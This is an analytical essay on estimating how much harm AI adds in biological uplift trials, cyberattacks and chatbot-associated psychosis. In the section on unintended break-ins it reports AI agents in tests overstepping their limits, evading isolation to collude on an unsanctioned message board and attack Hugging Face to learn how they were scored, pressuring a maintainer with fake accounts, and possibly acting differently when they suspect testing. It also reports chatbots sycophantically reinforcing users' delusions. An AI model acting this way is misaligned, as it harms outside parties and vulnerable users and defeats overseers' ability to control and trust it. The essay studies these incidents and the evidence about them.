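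Companies can release new models faster than researchers can run trials. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests that companies run before each release measure the right thing. The proposal depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial has worrying results, so it doesn't suit open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

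METR says it is unclear whether laboratory trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. The effect could be larger than the trial found, because participants might have learned to use the models better with more time, and other companies may build tools that make the same model more useful. It could also be smaller, because the trial provided a working laboratory, where good advice could help more than it would help someone working in a kitchen.

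### From uplift to risk

In the earlier formula for expected harm, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A laboratory trial provides evidence about only one part of $P$, and only for volunteers. It provides none about the number of attempts, $N$, or the harm from each success, $h$.

Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the tasks. Anyone who wanted to cause an epidemic would also face further steps after the laboratory work. Suppose that there are five stages, each with its own chance of success, and that the overall chance is their product. If AI multiplies the chance of success at one stage by 1.4 and doesn't affect the others, it multiplies the overall chance by 1.4 too. If it does the same at all five, the overall chance rises by a factor of

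$$1.4^5 \approx 5.4$$

Modest uplifts at each stage could combine into a large one, even if no single-stage trial was big enough to detect the uplift at its stage. But a large relative increase may still leave the overall probability of success tiny if one stage is nearly impossible. Anthropic points out that even a perfect written protocol for its virology task would leave a wide gap between having the protocol and getting the result, because the work is difficult for experts too.

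The volunteers differ from people who intend harm in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they had a well-equipped laboratory and safety officers. Someone with a serious plan might have stronger motives, several years to work and a few knowledgeable friends, but would probably have worse equipment and would need to avoid attention.

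An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose one novice in 20 is unusually good at working with models, and AI raises that person's chance of success from 10 to 40 per cent while doing nothing for the others. The average rises by only 1.5 percentage points. A group of 77 would include about four such people and gain about one extra success, too few to distinguish from luck. Yet those four may matter most. Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited more than others, but only the task of growing cells had enough successes for them to check.

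An uplift trial also can't show how many people would try, because the researchers set the task and every participant attempts it. Outside the trial, a model might encourage people who would otherwise never have begun, or persuade others that their plan was hopeless. If AI changes $N$, the number of people who try, it can alter the risk even without any uplift.

The number of deaths AI adds also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how likely they would be to succeed without AI, which the trials leave out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten people a year attempt a biological attack without AI, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and that a success would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.42, it adds 420 expected deaths a year. It would add 4,200 if 100 people tried, and 42 if only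 one did. A better trial could establish whether the multiplier is closer to 1.1 or 2.5, and the added deaths would be 15 times higher at 2.5 than at 1.1. Our uncertainty about the number of people who would try, and about their chances without AI, is probably at least that large.

Companies have to decide how to protect a model before these uncertainties are resolved. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because reliable safeguards take months to develop.

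## How many AI-assisted cyberattacks would have happened without AI?

Very few people have ever attempted a biological attack, but cyberattacks happen every day and many victims have to report them. Researchers can therefore count the harm from cyberattacks directly instead of inferring it from how well students do in a laboratory. But they have no control group, because they can't randomly assign criminals to work with or without AI. Attackers also hide their tools, so an investigator may know exactly which files they took but not whether they used AI.

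In a cyberattack, the AI may also do most of the work itself. Because the attack takes place on computers, an AI agent can carry out many steps in a row without a person, whereas a novice with a chatbot still has to carry out each laboratory step by hand. TECH+ reported in *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026) that the security company TrendAI had found attackers using 44 linked agents to automate the work from scouting a target to stealing its data. The skill of the person in charge probably matters much less in such an attack than in laboratory work.

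### Enabled, cheaper or merely present

When investigators find traces of a language model on an attacker's server, the model may have enabled an attack that this person could not have made otherwise, or it may have made a familiar attack cheaper or faster. It's also possible that someone used it only for an incidental task, such as tidying up notes, and that the same attack would have succeeded on the same day without it.

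We often can't determine from the traces alone which of these happened. Suppose attackers used AI in 70 of 100 attacks. Without it, they could not have carried out 10 of the 70, would not have had time for another 35, and would have carried out the remaining 25 anyway. AI therefore added 45 attacks. The headline "70 per cent of attacks involved AI" would be true but would overstate the difference AI made.

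### Familiar attacks and more victims

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It wrote that "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Compared with people working without such software, these agents were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

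This is a finding of amplification because the attackers already had the intention and the methods, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. But a familiar attack can produce many more victims if it becomes cheap enough.

Suppose a gang works 40 hours a week. Each target takes 20 hours and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the gang makes 104 attempts a year and has about 10 victims. With AI agents, each target takes only two hours of the gang's time. Only one attempt in 20 now succeeds, but the gang makes 1,040 attempts a year and has 52 victims. The excess fraction is 80 per cent, even though AI has halved the success rate and the gang is carrying out the same kind of attack as before.

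The gang could have made any one of those 52 successful attacks by hand, but not all of them in one year, because its old methods would have taken five. The claim that the gang could have done this without AI can therefore be true of each attack but very misleading about how many it could have made that year.

Speed can also create victims who would otherwise have escaped altogether. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Suppose attackers would take nine years on average to find a particular weakness, while its owner would take one year to notice and fix it. If each has a constant chance of finding it per day, the chance that the attackers get there first is

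$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 1} = \frac{1}{10}$$

If AI cuts the attackers' average time to one year, the chance of a breach rises to one half. Without AI, some of these breaches would have happened later, but most would never have happened, because the owner would have repaired the weakness in time.

Owners can use AI too. If it also made them nine times faster, the chance would return to one in ten. A fair comparison with a world without AI has to take away the defenders' AI as well as the attackers'. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. But the agency's David Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough.

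The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This affects what organisations should do, and perhaps who should pay, but it doesn't make AI's contribution any smaller. A breach can depend on both a neglected weakness and a fast search for it, just as a cancer can depend on both smoking and alcohol.

AI can enable an attack even if the attack uses no new methods. A well-known method can still be beyond a particular person's ability, or beyond a particular group's when the target is in another country. *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) cites experts who said that AI agents and open-source hacking tools had made it easier for criminals to overcome the Japanese language barrier.

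The finding may also not hold for long. The NCSC had earlier forecast that, until 2027, AI would enhance existing methods rather than create new ones. On 1 December 2026, a week after its statement, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counts the personal data breaches that companies report after someone has gained unauthorised access. Its summary of recent trends, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives 166 reports for April, 163 for May, 185 for June, 303 for September and 830 for the first 16 days of October.

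If we assume an old rate of 200 reports a month, slightly more than in any month of spring, we would expect about 107 in 16 days. The other 723, or 87 per cent, are excess. Other baselines give somewhat different answers. The first row of the table uses the total of 1,256 for the year to March 2026 from *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff.

| Baseline | Expected in 16 days | Excess | Excess as a share of 830 |
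|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the year to March 2026 | 55 | 775 | 93% |
| Average for April to June 2026 | 90 | 740 | 89% |
| 200 a month | 107 | 723 | 87% |
| September 2026 | 162 | 668 | 81% |
| September, plus the same growth as from August to September | 202 | 628 | 76% |

Whichever row we choose, something changed in October. But the excess includes the effects of everything that changed, so it equals AI's share only if AI was the only change. If criminals were already using AI in spring, the baselines include its effects too, and some of the 90 expected reports are also attributable to AI.

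Part of the rise may come from multiple reports of the same attack. The commission warns that when a company outsources its data handling, both the company and the contractor may report the same event. A single attack on a contractor with many clients could therefore produce hundreds of reports. *City of Osaka warns of data breach impacting 1 million* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on 2 November that exposed data from nearly 400 customers of one email service. If that attack had happened a month earlier and every customer had reported it, it would have accounted for more than half of the excess.

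Double reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because attacks on contractors seem to have become more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) cites a survey by the MM Research Institute that found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of business cloud services until the summer and 52 in November.

The commission also counts reports by the month they arrive, and companies must report within days of discovering a breach. As news of the attacks spread, some companies may have checked their systems and found intrusions from months before. In 24 per cent of the October reports, the number of people affected was still unknown, compared with 6 per cent in spring. Many companies may have only just started to investigate, or may have been reporting suspicions as a precaution. But reports of breaches affecting more than a million people went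 from 7 in all of April, May and June to 22 in 16 days, so minor incidents can't explain the whole increase.

### What else could explain the rise?

Criminals may have had other reasons to turn to Japan. Tom Kellermann of TrendAI told Anderson and colleagues that many of the attacks came from well-known Russian-speaking groups, sometimes in suspected collaboration with North Korean hackers. Experts also pointed to Japan's outdated systems, though these can't explain a sudden rise unless attackers had only recently become able or willing to exploit them. Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecom company NTT, told Greig that the surge followed a new law giving the government stronger powers to respond to cyberattacks. Matsubara said many countries would like to know how quickly Japan would react. Flaws in the programming language PHP also alarmed companies later in October,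 but they came too late to affect the count.

| Possible explanation | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Many clients reported the same attack | A count of separate attacks, linking each client to its contractor |
| Companies found old breaches | The date each intrusion began, and the number of attacks on decoy computers |
| Criminal groups turned to Japan | The same groups' attacks on other countries before and after |
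| Governments tested Japan's response | The identity of the attackers, and the timing of attacks relative to the law |
| AI made attacks possible or cheaper | Traces of AI in a random sample of attacks, and the hours of human work behind each |

There is direct evidence that AI was involved. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to security incidents, examined servers that attackers may have used and confirmed the use of AI to look for known weaknesses and to carry out attacks. Its report, *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026), adds that the servers had also attacked services for other parts of the world. *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (Inoue, 2026) reports that a week earlier, experts from three security companies had said it was harder to deny the misuse of AI than to accept it. Matsubara agrees that AI tools appear to be involved but says not every breach in the wave is due to them.

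The servers that JPCERT/CC found are not a random sample, and the sample could be biased either way. Careful attackers may leave no trace of AI, which would make its use look rarer than it is. But the NCSC says that the current software is noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may notice attacks with AI more often than attacks without it. AI probably explains a good part of Japan's surge, since Britain saw a rise in AI-assisted attacks at about the same time, but attributing 87 per cent of the surge to AI would require far better data.

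### Trials of people with and without AI

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. For *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues at Meta recruited 62 Meta employees. Half specialised in testing security by attacking systems, and half had technical jobs but no such experience. Everyone first attempted a practice exercise with only the internet, then a different exercise of similar difficulty with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The novices completed about 22 per cent more stages with the model, but participants overall showed no statistically significant improvement.

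This is weak evidence about today's attacks. The model dates from 2024, and it answered questions instead of doing the work. Every participant used it in the second exercise, so practice from the first could also explain some of the novices' gain.

Such a trial could also miss the effect the NCSC describes. In the gang example, AI lowered the success rate of each attempt but allowed so many more attempts that there were five times as many victims. If a trial gave people one target and recorded whether they succeeded, researchers would conclude that AI had made them worse at carrying out attacks. To measure this effect, researchers would need to record how much human time and money each success takes, or let people choose how many targets to attack.

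AI can also affect security through the code that defenders write. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), a trial with 58 students, Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Students with an assistant made critical security errors at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than students without one. Both trials used assistants that are now very old, and current models may well write safer code than most students. Still, if AI does leave a weakness in a company's software, an investigator who searches only the attacker's server will not find AI's contribution.

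### Whose AI was it in the Binance theft?

In late October 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

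The Binance hack is not a clear case of an AI-assisted attack, because the AI tool involved was one of Binance's own. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the victim's own AI tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, the thieves' own AI added little or nothing. The theft may still have depended on Binance's AI. Without it, the thieves, who had prepared for months, would surely have looked for another way in, but nobody outside the gang can say whether they would have found one or how much they would have taken. Either way, restricting criminals' access to AI models would have done little to prevent the theft, whereas Binance could have protected its tool better.

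### Break-ins that no user intended

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had asked the models to attack something, but did not want them to attack anyone real. Since no malicious user already intended these break-ins, the AI did not merely amplify an existing plan, and the break-ins would not have happened without the agents. The remaining question is how much they depended on the developer, who trained the model, and how much on the operator, who set up the test.

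The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

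Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both failures could have been necessary for the incidents to happen. A correct set-up would have kept the models away from real systems, and a more careful model might have stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. The operator's share and the developer's share can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, as with predisposition and chatbot use.

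In another July test, the developer and the operator were different organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

In a test like this, unlike in a case like Martin's, testers can run an agent through the same scenario many times and change one thing. The institute did so in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief that everything was simulated probably doesn't explain its behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that the developer's training made a difference.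 But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and they might behave differently when they don't suspect it. The operator's part is easier to establish, because none of these models could have reached the project without an internet connection.

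## What do patient records and surveys show about chatbots and psychosis?

Someone with psychosis may hear voices that others don't, think in a disorganised way, or have delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), cases linked to chatbots mostly involve delusions. The paper uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it.

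Psychosis often develops gradually. Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* describes a continuum from odd ideas and fleeting hallucinations, which are common, to severe delusions, which are rare. Schizophrenia and related disorders follow an early phase, usually between the late teens and mid-twenties, in which people have milder symptoms and begin to function less well. Some people in this phase never develop a disorder. For the others, the first episode begins when the symptoms become full psychosis, but they often don't see a doctor until weeks or months later. It can therefore be hard to tell whether chatbot use or the illness came first.

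### Three possibilities and four roles

In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports three possibilities raised by the UCSF psychiatrist Karthik Sarma. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, as his patient's showers were. It may bring on psychosis in someone who might otherwise never have had it, as some drugs and lack of sleep can. Or it may make a predisposed person ill sooner or more severely. Without the chatbot, the person would have had the same illness in the first case, no illness in the second, and a later or milder one in the third.

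Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux instead classify cases by the chatbot's role: catalyst of new psychosis, amplifier of existing psychosis, co-author, or object. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the amplifier role applies to patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. His example of a co-author is a chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the queen.

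The roles don't correspond neatly to Sarma's possibilities. A chatbot can be the object of a delusion and also make it worse, for instance by agreeing that it is conscious. A patient's history can also show that a chatbot was not a catalyst without showing how the patient would have fared if they had not used it.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied these labels to patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. After they kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes, 73 patients remained.

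Seventeen of the 73 had used AI in ordinary ways, such as looking for recipes. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes didn't mention any chatbot use. The notes of the remaining 28 suggested that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, and Bergson and colleagues classified these cases as AI psychosis. Delusions have long reflected the technology of their time, so a rise in delusions about AI doesn't necessarily mean that more people are becoming psychotic.

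The raters labelled the chatbot an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none; one case fitted none of the labels. Yet 17 of the 28 patients (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the patients who had used AI in ordinary ways and 29 per cent of those who only had delusions about AI.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. One of them, Julia Sheffield, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that early symptoms are confusing and that people turn to AI because "they are hungry for answers". In that case the symptoms would first lead to the chatbot use, which is reverse causation, but the chatbot's answers could then make the symptoms worse. People looked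 for such answers before chatbots existed, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often type questions related to their delusions into search engines.

The high share of first episodes could also come partly from how clinicians write notes. If someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years relapses, the old diagnosis seems to explain it. If a 23-year-old becomes psychotic for the first time, the clinician has more reason to ask what changed recently and to write down the answer. The study can't separate this explanation from greater vulnerability, because nobody asked every patient the same questions about AI.

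Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with users. That period covers about 23 of the study's 40 months, so it would have included about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about AI psychosis, so the eight additional cases are weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

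### How a chatbot can amplify a first episode

There were 17 first episodes and 18 amplifiers among the 28 patients, so at least seven patients must be in both groups. A patient with no earlier episode can still be in the amplifier group because Bergson and colleagues defined an amplifier as something that worsens existing *symptoms*, and symptoms can begin long before a patient first sees a psychiatrist.

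Lena, an invented patient aged 23, begins to suspect in September that her flatmates are leaving her signs. In November she asks a chatbot about the signs, and it helps her interpret them. By January she is certain they are real, and in March her parents take her to hospital. If her illness began in September, the chatbot amplified it. If it began in January, with the first firm delusion, the chatbot came before the illness and could be a catalyst. Under Torous's description, the chatbot can't have been an amplifier in either case, because she had no documented history of psychosis in November.

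We can't tell from these labels what would have happened without the chatbot. Lena's suspicions might have faded by Christmas, in which case a chatbot labelled an "amplifier" turned a passing worry into a psychotic illness. Or she might have ended up in the same hospital in March anyway, in which case the chatbot made no difference, even if it was labelled a catalyst. The three Vanderbilt cases in which the chatbot was labelled a catalyst are therefore a poor estimate of how many people would have stayed well without it. Applying that label to every first episode would raise the count to 17, but that would be a poor estimate too.

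Earlier treatment for other problems makes the labels still harder to apply. Bergson and colleagues apply the catalyst label only to people who were previously healthy, but 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient treatment. Even if all 11 patients in a later episode had such a history, so did at least 13 of the 17 in their first episode. If the records count only treatment before the episode, at most four of the 17 could have qualified as previously healthy, even if most had never had a delusion before.

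The same difficulty arises in the case report by Pierre and colleagues. The patient, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never been psychotic, so ChatGPT could have been a catalyst under Torous's definition. But she was already in treatment for depression and anxiety, so she wasn't previously healthy. When her delusions returned three months later, she had a documented history of psychosis, so no chatbot could count as a catalyst, whatever it did. By then she was using a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

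Pierre and colleagues had the patient's chat logs, which most records lack. In the first episode, ChatGPT told her that it couldn't replace her dead brother, but also that tools for digital resurrection were "emerging in real life". They concluded from the logs that the chatbot was not merely the object of her delusions, as a television might be, though logs can't show how she would have been without it.

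*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and deterioration, rather than the primary cause. In either of the two reported cases, the illness could have depended on both the chatbot and something else, so the reports do not necessarily contradict each other.

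Sarma, Pierre and researchers at Stanford have planned a study to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories. For patients like Lena, the logs could at least help show when the odd ideas first appeared and whether the chatbot's replies changed them.

### 185 reports from a support group

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians read the accounts in pairs and found descriptions of delusions in 102. In half of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs.

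The raters coded a suspected new mental illness in 83 of the 185 accounts (44.9 per cent) and a worsening of an existing one in 21 (11.4 per cent). Suspected new illness was about four times as common as worsening, whereas at Vanderbilt amplifiers were six times as common as catalysts.

| | New | Existing | New for each existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, by label (catalyst or amplifier) | 3 | 18 | 0.2 |
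| Vanderbilt, by episode (first or later) | 17 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Reports from the people affected | 30 | 14 | 2.1 |
| Reports from others | 53 | 7 | 7.6 |
| All 185 reports | 83 | 21 | 4.0 |

Much of the gap disappears if we compare the Vanderbilt episodes (1.5) with the reports from the people affected (2.1). The categories still differ, since the new illnesses in the reports include problems other than psychosis. But the original contrast between 0.2 and 4.0 comes largely from the choice of definition and informant.

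The form for relatives and others did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so their reports could easily make an illness look newer than it was. Only 9 per cent of their reports mention an earlier diagnosis, compared with 55 per cent of reports from the people affected. The raters also found new illness hard to identify. They agreed on it in 74 per cent of accounts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35.

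People in the middle of a delusion seldom recognise that they are ill, so they are unlikely to report that a chatbot has harmed them, but their relatives can. This failure to recognise one's own illness, called loss of insight, appears in 60 per cent of the reports from others and 22 per cent of those from the people affected. Leaving out relatives' reports would therefore exclude many of the most severe cases.

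The way researchers find cases can reverse the ratio even if every diagnosis is right. Write $q_{\text{new}}$ and $q_{\text{old}}$ for the chances that a new illness and a worsened old one end up in the data. Then

$$\text{ratio in the data} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{q_{\text{new}}}{q_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose chatbots cause 100 new illnesses in a city and worsen 100 existing ones. A hospital's notes include 5 of the new illnesses and 30 of the worsened ones, because people already in treatment see clinicians regularly. A support group hears about 20 of the new illnesses and 5 of the worsened ones, because families who already know about an illness are less likely to blame a chatbot for it. Even though both count correctly, the hospital reports six worsened illnesses for each new one, while the support group reports four new illnesses for each worsened one.

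Both kinds of selection are plausible here. Bergson and colleagues included only patients at one medical centre who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Only 30 per cent of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied mention that the person saw a health professional, although others may have seen one without mentioning it. Someone who spent a month convinced they had made a great scientific discovery and then recovered at home might fill in the support group's form but would not appear in the medical centre's records.

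The support group's data have a similar problem with dates. The reported harms mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, but they add that growing use could also explain the timing. The timing could also reflect the opening of the reporting form in August 2025, because people may be more likely to report recent events.

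### Harms and apparent benefits in Denmark

Psychiatrists in Denmark searched patients' notes for all kinds of harm linked to chatbots, and also recorded uses that seemed to help. The study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, covered nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings generated by ChatGPT.

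The search found 126 patients, and for 38 of them the notes suggested that chatbot use might have been harmful. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. But 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

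We can't subtract the 32 from the 38 to show that chatbots harmed six people on balance, because the harms and benefits may differ greatly in severity and nobody knows how any of these patients would have done without a chatbot. Patients and staff may also mention a crisis more often than a helpful conversation. If some of the benefits are real, though, they would offset some of the harm, so any comparison of total illness between users and non-users would understate it.

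Mentions of harmful use increased over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, told Aarhus University that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among staff. He still thinks the 38 patients are "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what someone had written down. Such a search does miss cases, but it can also include patients whose illness would have taken the same course without a chatbot.

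### Do people at risk use chatbots more?

Surveys can reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website that pays research participants. They analysed answers from 952, who completed a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis. About 28 per cent scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. This is a loose screening category, and only a clinician could say who was really at high risk.

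The two groups were about equally likely to have tried generative AI (90 per cent of those at elevated risk and 88 per cent of the others), but they used it differently.

| Among people who had used generative AI | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 22% | 10% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 9.5% |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13% | 10% |
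| See it as a therapist | 46.5% | 22% |
| See it as a friend | 51% | 29% |
| Say that it helps them understand secret messages meant only for them | 24% | 7% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in session length. The last row describes almost exactly what Martin did with his chatbot. But the symptom questionnaire and the questions about AI overlap, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge, so someone with unusual beliefs could score highly on both even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of the questions could also pick up ordinary political opinions. Among people at low risk, 15 per cent agreed that the powerful are essentially using AI to try to take control of the world.

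The survey shows how misleading a simple comparison of heavy and light users could be. Of the people who used AI several times a day, 47 per cent were at elevated risk, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it less. Suppose chatbots had no effect on psychosis, all new cases came from the elevated-risk group, and everyone in that group was equally likely to fall ill. Heavy users would still fall ill 1.8 times as often as light users. A researcher who took that ratio as causal would wrongly attribute 45 per cent of the heavy users' cases to chatbots.

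Adjusting for symptoms would remove this bias, but if frequent use had caused some of the early symptoms, the adjustment would also remove part of the real effect. To avoid both errors, researchers would need to measure people's symptoms before they started using chatbots heavily and then follow them over time. Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once, and they say their results don't show whether chatbot use affects symptoms or symptoms affect chatbot use.

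### OpenAI's figure and the number of cases expected anyway

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, a state of abnormally high energy and little need for sleep. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put the number at 560,000 people.

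Many of the 560,000 may have been false alarms. OpenAI compares its system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. If the system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. The system will also have missed some people who were ill. We also can't multiply 560,000 by 52 to get a yearly figure, because the system may have flagged many of the same people week after week.

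How many people would we expect to develop psychosis without any effect from chatbots? Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year. All the studies appeared before ChatGPT did, so chatbots can't have influenced the rate. For 800 million people, it gives

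$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \approx 213{,}000 \text{ new cases a year}$$

or about 4,100 a week. The 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7, which corresponds to between 176,000 and 254,000 cases a year. The real uncertainty is greater, because rates varied widely between places and 79 per cent of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed were from Europe. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and if they are younger than the people in those studies, their rate is probably higher.

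The difference between the 560,000 flagged users and the 4,100 new cases expected in a week doesn't measure the harm done by ChatGPT. The flagged users include people who have been ill for years and people with mania but no psychosis, while the expected cases include only new psychotic disorders that would occur without chatbots. To estimate an effect, we would also need the number of new cases that actually occurred among users, and a good reason to think the old rate would have applied to them without chatbots.

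Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate, 0.013 per cent of patients, "converges with" OpenAI's figures of 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages. But 0.07 is more than five times 0.013, and there is no reason to expect a share of psychiatric patients over 40 months to match a share of messages. It is also a coincidence that the 38 Danish patients make up 0.07 per cent of those in the study, the same as OpenAI's figure for weekly users.

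The expected number of cases is still useful for judging anecdotes. All 213,000 people would, by definition, be using ChatGPT every week, so many would have talked to it shortly before they fell ill even if it were harmless. The 185 accounts sent to the support group are less than 0.1% of that number. They are valuable descriptions of what can happen, but they can't show whether psychosis has become more common.

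A substantial effect could also go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate of new psychosis by 5 per cent, they would cause more than 10,000 extra cases a year among 800 million users, but the total of about 223,000 would still be well within the range expected without chatbots. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients and never saw one. Psychiatric News reports that Vanderbilt's clinicians began their study because they had seen a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Neither impression is much evidence for or against an effect of this size, because a clinic that normally sees 100 people a year with new psychosis would see 105, and chance alone commonly moves such a total up or down by ten.

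## What can experiments show about chatbots' effect on mental health?

Researchers have searched records and surveyed users. They have also studied how a conversation might make someone ill, and run trials in which they assign participants to particular chatbots.

### How a belief could grow in conversation

Lena thinks her flatmates are leaving signs, and she asks a chatbot about them. It praises her for noticing and suggests what the signs might mean. She treats this as a second opinion, although it is based only on her own account, and becomes more certain. The next evening she tells the chatbot that her flatmates are planning something. Its reply depends on the conversation so far, which now includes her stronger belief and its own earlier agreement, so it will probably go further too.

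Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this process bidirectional belief amplification. (A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) They attribute the chatbot's part in it to training. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the replies, and people like agreement, so the models learn to agree too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. Users contribute through ordinary habits, such as giving more weight to information that fits what they already believe. People who become attached to a chatbot may also see less of friends who would have disagreed with them.

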